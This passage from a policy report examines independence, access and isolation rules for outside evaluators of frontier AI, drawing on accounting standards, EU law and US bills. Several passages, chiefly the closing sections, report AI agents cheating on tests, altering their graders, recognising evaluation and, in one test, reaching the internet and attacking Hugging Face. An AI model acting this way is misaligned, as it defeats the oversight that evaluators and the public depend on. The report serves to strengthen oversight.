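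This order is practical, but at the two lower levels, the only ones feasible at present, the developer can still choose and pay its auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the reform. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

They would also forbid lead auditors to hold direct shares in the company they audit. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them, because so many specialists own shares in AI companies that a full ban might leave too few auditors. A company could get around the rule by having a lead auditor sign the report while a subcontractor who owns shares does the audit. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings would at least make one person answerable for them.

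An audit firm should also avoid "material revenue dependence on any single client". Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. If all clients paid the same, a firm would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm could hardly stay within these limits without other work. If four developers each paid it $1 million, it would need more than about $2.7 million from other clients to keep each developer below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

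A revenue limit can also miss the main conflict of interest. Anthropic's fees would be far below either threshold for a firm of Accenture's size, but Accenture would still have a business selling services built on Claude.

### How much access is enough

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues break access down into the model, information about the model, and time.

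An evaluator can have black-box, grey-box or white-box access to the model. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, and sometimes the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect the whole model and train it further.

Seeing a model's output probabilities can save an evaluator a lot of work. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 60% of the time, an evaluator who sees only its answers needs 100 attempts to estimate that rate with a standard error of about five percentage points. An evaluator who sees the probabilities may be able to read the rate directly. But the probabilities can also help someone work out the model's size and design, which is one reason developers withhold them.

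Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. This access lets evaluators look for evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes, although methods for interpreting such evidence are still immature.

Charnock and colleagues match three levels of access to the Code's terms. Black-box access with little information corresponds to "best practice", grey-box access with substantial information to "the state of the art", and white-box access with comprehensive information to "more innovative" methods. This is their interpretation of the Code, not a regulator's ruling. A developer could cite it to defend fairly shallow access, because it counts black-box access as best practice.

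The length of an evaluation matters as much as its depth. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can find faults in their own methods and rerun the tests, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. Longer evaluations also take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release.

Security is the developers' main argument for limiting access. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, has drawn up a matrix that lists the risks and possible controls for each kind of access. Such a matrix could help developers and evaluators discuss a particular danger, such as the theft of model weights, instead of treating security as a reason to refuse all access. To discourage refusals, Brundage and colleagues propose borrowing a practice from accounting, in which the auditor draws an unfavourable conclusion when a company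 refuses access without a good reason.

### Rules for inspectors and accountants

ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies, takes a direct approach to independence. Its 2012 edition divides inspection bodies into three types:

- Type A bodies must be "independent of the parties involved". They may not design, make, supply, own or maintain the things they inspect, or use them beyond what their own operations need.
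- Type B bodies are separate, identifiable parts of a larger organisation and inspect only for that organisation.
- Type C bodies may also design or supply what they inspect, and may work for outside clients, but must keep the people who inspect apart from those who do the other work.

A developer's internal safety team resembles a type B body. Accenture could hardly qualify as a type A body for Claude, and neither could Goodfire for an OpenAI model it had helped debug. Readers could use these labels to see quickly what kind of evaluator produced a report, but not to conclude that anyone's judgement is wrong.

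American rules for company auditors go further. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's general test, an accountant is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew the facts would doubt that the accountant was "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". Nobody has to prove that the accountant favoured the client. A similar test would be especially useful in AI evaluation, where critics can often document an evaluator's ties but not their effect on a finding.

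An audit firm may not have a direct business relationship with its client, apart from ordinary purchases and professional services. Under that rule, Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would almost certainly disqualify it from auditing Anthropic. The accountants' professional code also requires an auditor to leave an assignment while discussing a job with the client. A similar rule for AI evaluators would have removed the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic.

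After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave the choice of auditor to independent directors on the board's audit committee. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, but its managers have less influence. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms' work. Brundage and colleagues want a comparable "auditor of auditors" for AI, with power to withdraw accreditation. Inspections by such a body could serve the same purpose as the repeat measurements in Gujarat, provided inspectors examined the underlying evidence as well as the auditor's paperwork.

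When a listed company changes its auditor, it must disclose the change and any recent disagreements between them, and the outgoing auditor must publicly confirm or dispute the company's account. No such rule covered METR's report on four developers, so a company could have withdrawn from it without disclosing that.

### European law

The EU AI Act contains the most explicit statutory language on independence. Notified bodies must be "independent of the provider of a high-risk AI system" they assess, and of its competitors. They and their assessors may not help develop such systems or offer consultancy that would compromise their judgement. If they aren't satisfied with a provider's tests, they can run their own.

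These rules cover few of the agents discussed here. The Act requires an outside check mainly for certain biometric systems and for AI in products that already need one, such as medical devices. A general-purpose coding agent does not need a notified body merely because it is very capable. The main duties for high-risk systems have also not yet taken effect. The Act prohibits many conflicts of interest, but it usually lets the provider choose and hire its own notified body, which is the conflict that undermined the audits in Gujarat.

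The Code of Practice is more relevant to frontier models. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Developers of the most capable models promise to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" alongside their own staff. They don't have to if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and find nobody suitable. The second exception could excuse a developer whose terms no good evaluator would accept.

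The Code also forbids signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's permission. This is broader than a promise not to train on the tests, because it also rules out using them to choose between trial versions. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar rule, though compliance is as hard to check as it is for any no-logging agreement.

According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must describe outside evaluations in a report on each model, keep detailed records for at least ten years, and protect whistleblowers. The records could help a regulator investigate a disputed evaluation years later, even if the staff involved have left.

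### American laws and bills

The clearest American requirement is in Illinois, where SB 315 requires a yearly independent audit starting in 2028. Developers must "retain", or hire, the auditor themselves, so how independent the auditor must be depends on how strictly the state interprets "independent". The federal FRONTIER Act takes the same approach but is still a bill.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private organisations certify AI models under state supervision. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against some lawsuits over harm the models caused. The bill did not become law in that form. Such a defence gives developers a reason to seek assessment, but it also makes a lenient assessor more valuable to them. In the auditing inequality, an assessor that can offer legal protection has more future business to lose by refusing to certify a model.

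AB 1405, a bill the California Assembly passed in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also accept reports of auditor misconduct. The register would help once somebody noticed misconduct, but the agency would need inspections to detect careless or biased audits itself.

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, some of the legislators behind these measures also ask developers to agree on how to pace AI development in a way that is "independently verifiable by third parties" (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). To verify such an agreement, outsiders would have to find training runs that a company had not disclosed. Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, that generally requires at least AAL-3.

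One of the White House's two separate initiatives is a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models before release. The Next Web reports that officials completed it on 1 August 2026 and showed it only to selected companies. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than 25 organisations argue that secrecy disadvantages smaller and open-source developers and could enable regulatory capture. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the review follows its own rules.

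The other is the White House Accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press and Forbes reported that month. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that appoints a friendly auditor, or none, faces no legal penalty under it.

### Which known failures the rules would have prevented

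Bans on payment by results, limits on revenue from one client and Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund reduce only an evaluator's financial dependence. METR takes no fees from developers, so it would satisfy all three, but it would still depend on developers for access. A right of access for qualified evaluators would reduce that dependence more than any rule on fees.

In the FrontierMath case, a duty to disclose funding would have revealed OpenAI's role from the start, but only if Epoch AI had refused the contract that forbade disclosure. SecureBio's practice of withholding solutions from developers would have prevented the more serious problem, OpenAI's access to the solutions. Neither rule would have stopped Arena from letting developers test many versions privately and publish the best. To prevent that, Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which the evaluator records its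 questions, measures and criteria before it sees any results. The record would also have to list every version tested.

A redaction disclosure standard like SecureBio's would have helped readers of METR and Redwood's summary of OpenAI's monitoring system, because METR and Redwood would have had to indicate whether OpenAI's redactions affected their conclusions. It would have made little difference for METR's November report on Anthropic, since readers already knew about the redactions and still couldn't check the conclusion.

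Protection from retaliation is the weakest part of the voluntary texts. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) describes a 2024 letter in which researchers asked for legal protection for good-faith testing, and for independent reviewers to decide who gets access so that companies could not pick their own evaluators. These measures would help outsiders who risk losing their accounts, but not employees who talk to evaluators. The Code's whistleblower protections and American law on reporting fraud cover some employees, yet an ordinary conversation with an outside evaluator may not count as whistleblowing. After OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, the need for a clause protecting these conversations is fairly obvious. A contract could name the evaluator as an authorised recipient of safety information and forbid the developer to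 punish employees for answering the evaluator's questions.

### The missing rule on technical isolation

None of the rules in the first table expressly requires an evaluator to keep an agent away from its grader or from the internet, though several come close. Brundage and colleagues ask for test environments that the developer cannot observe or influence, and include hardware attestation at AAL-4, but this does not necessarily stop the agent from observing or influencing the environment. OpenAI asks evaluators to look for cheating and report it, which helps readers interpret the affected scores but does not prevent the cheating.

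NIST (2026), the US standards institute, offers developers voluntary blind tests in which the data stay in a sequestered environment. The programme imposes no requirements on other evaluators, and hiding the data would not by itself stop an agent from altering its grader during a test.

Irregular could therefore have met every clause on payment, shares, access and publication while its test machines were connected to the internet. Better conflict-of-interest clauses would not have protected Hugging Face either. The evaluators' standard could require a written isolation guarantee for every agent test, a check of all network connections before the first run, and a log the agent cannot access. Developers' contracts could require the same of their own staff and contractors, since OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

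A written guarantee would be of little use unless someone tested it, as the open connection at Irregular showed. An accreditor could ask to see the results of the connection check, or could run a harmless program in the sandbox that tries to connect to outside systems. Either test would take far less time than reading transcripts after a break-in, and would work equally well on an evaluator that takes no money from anyone.
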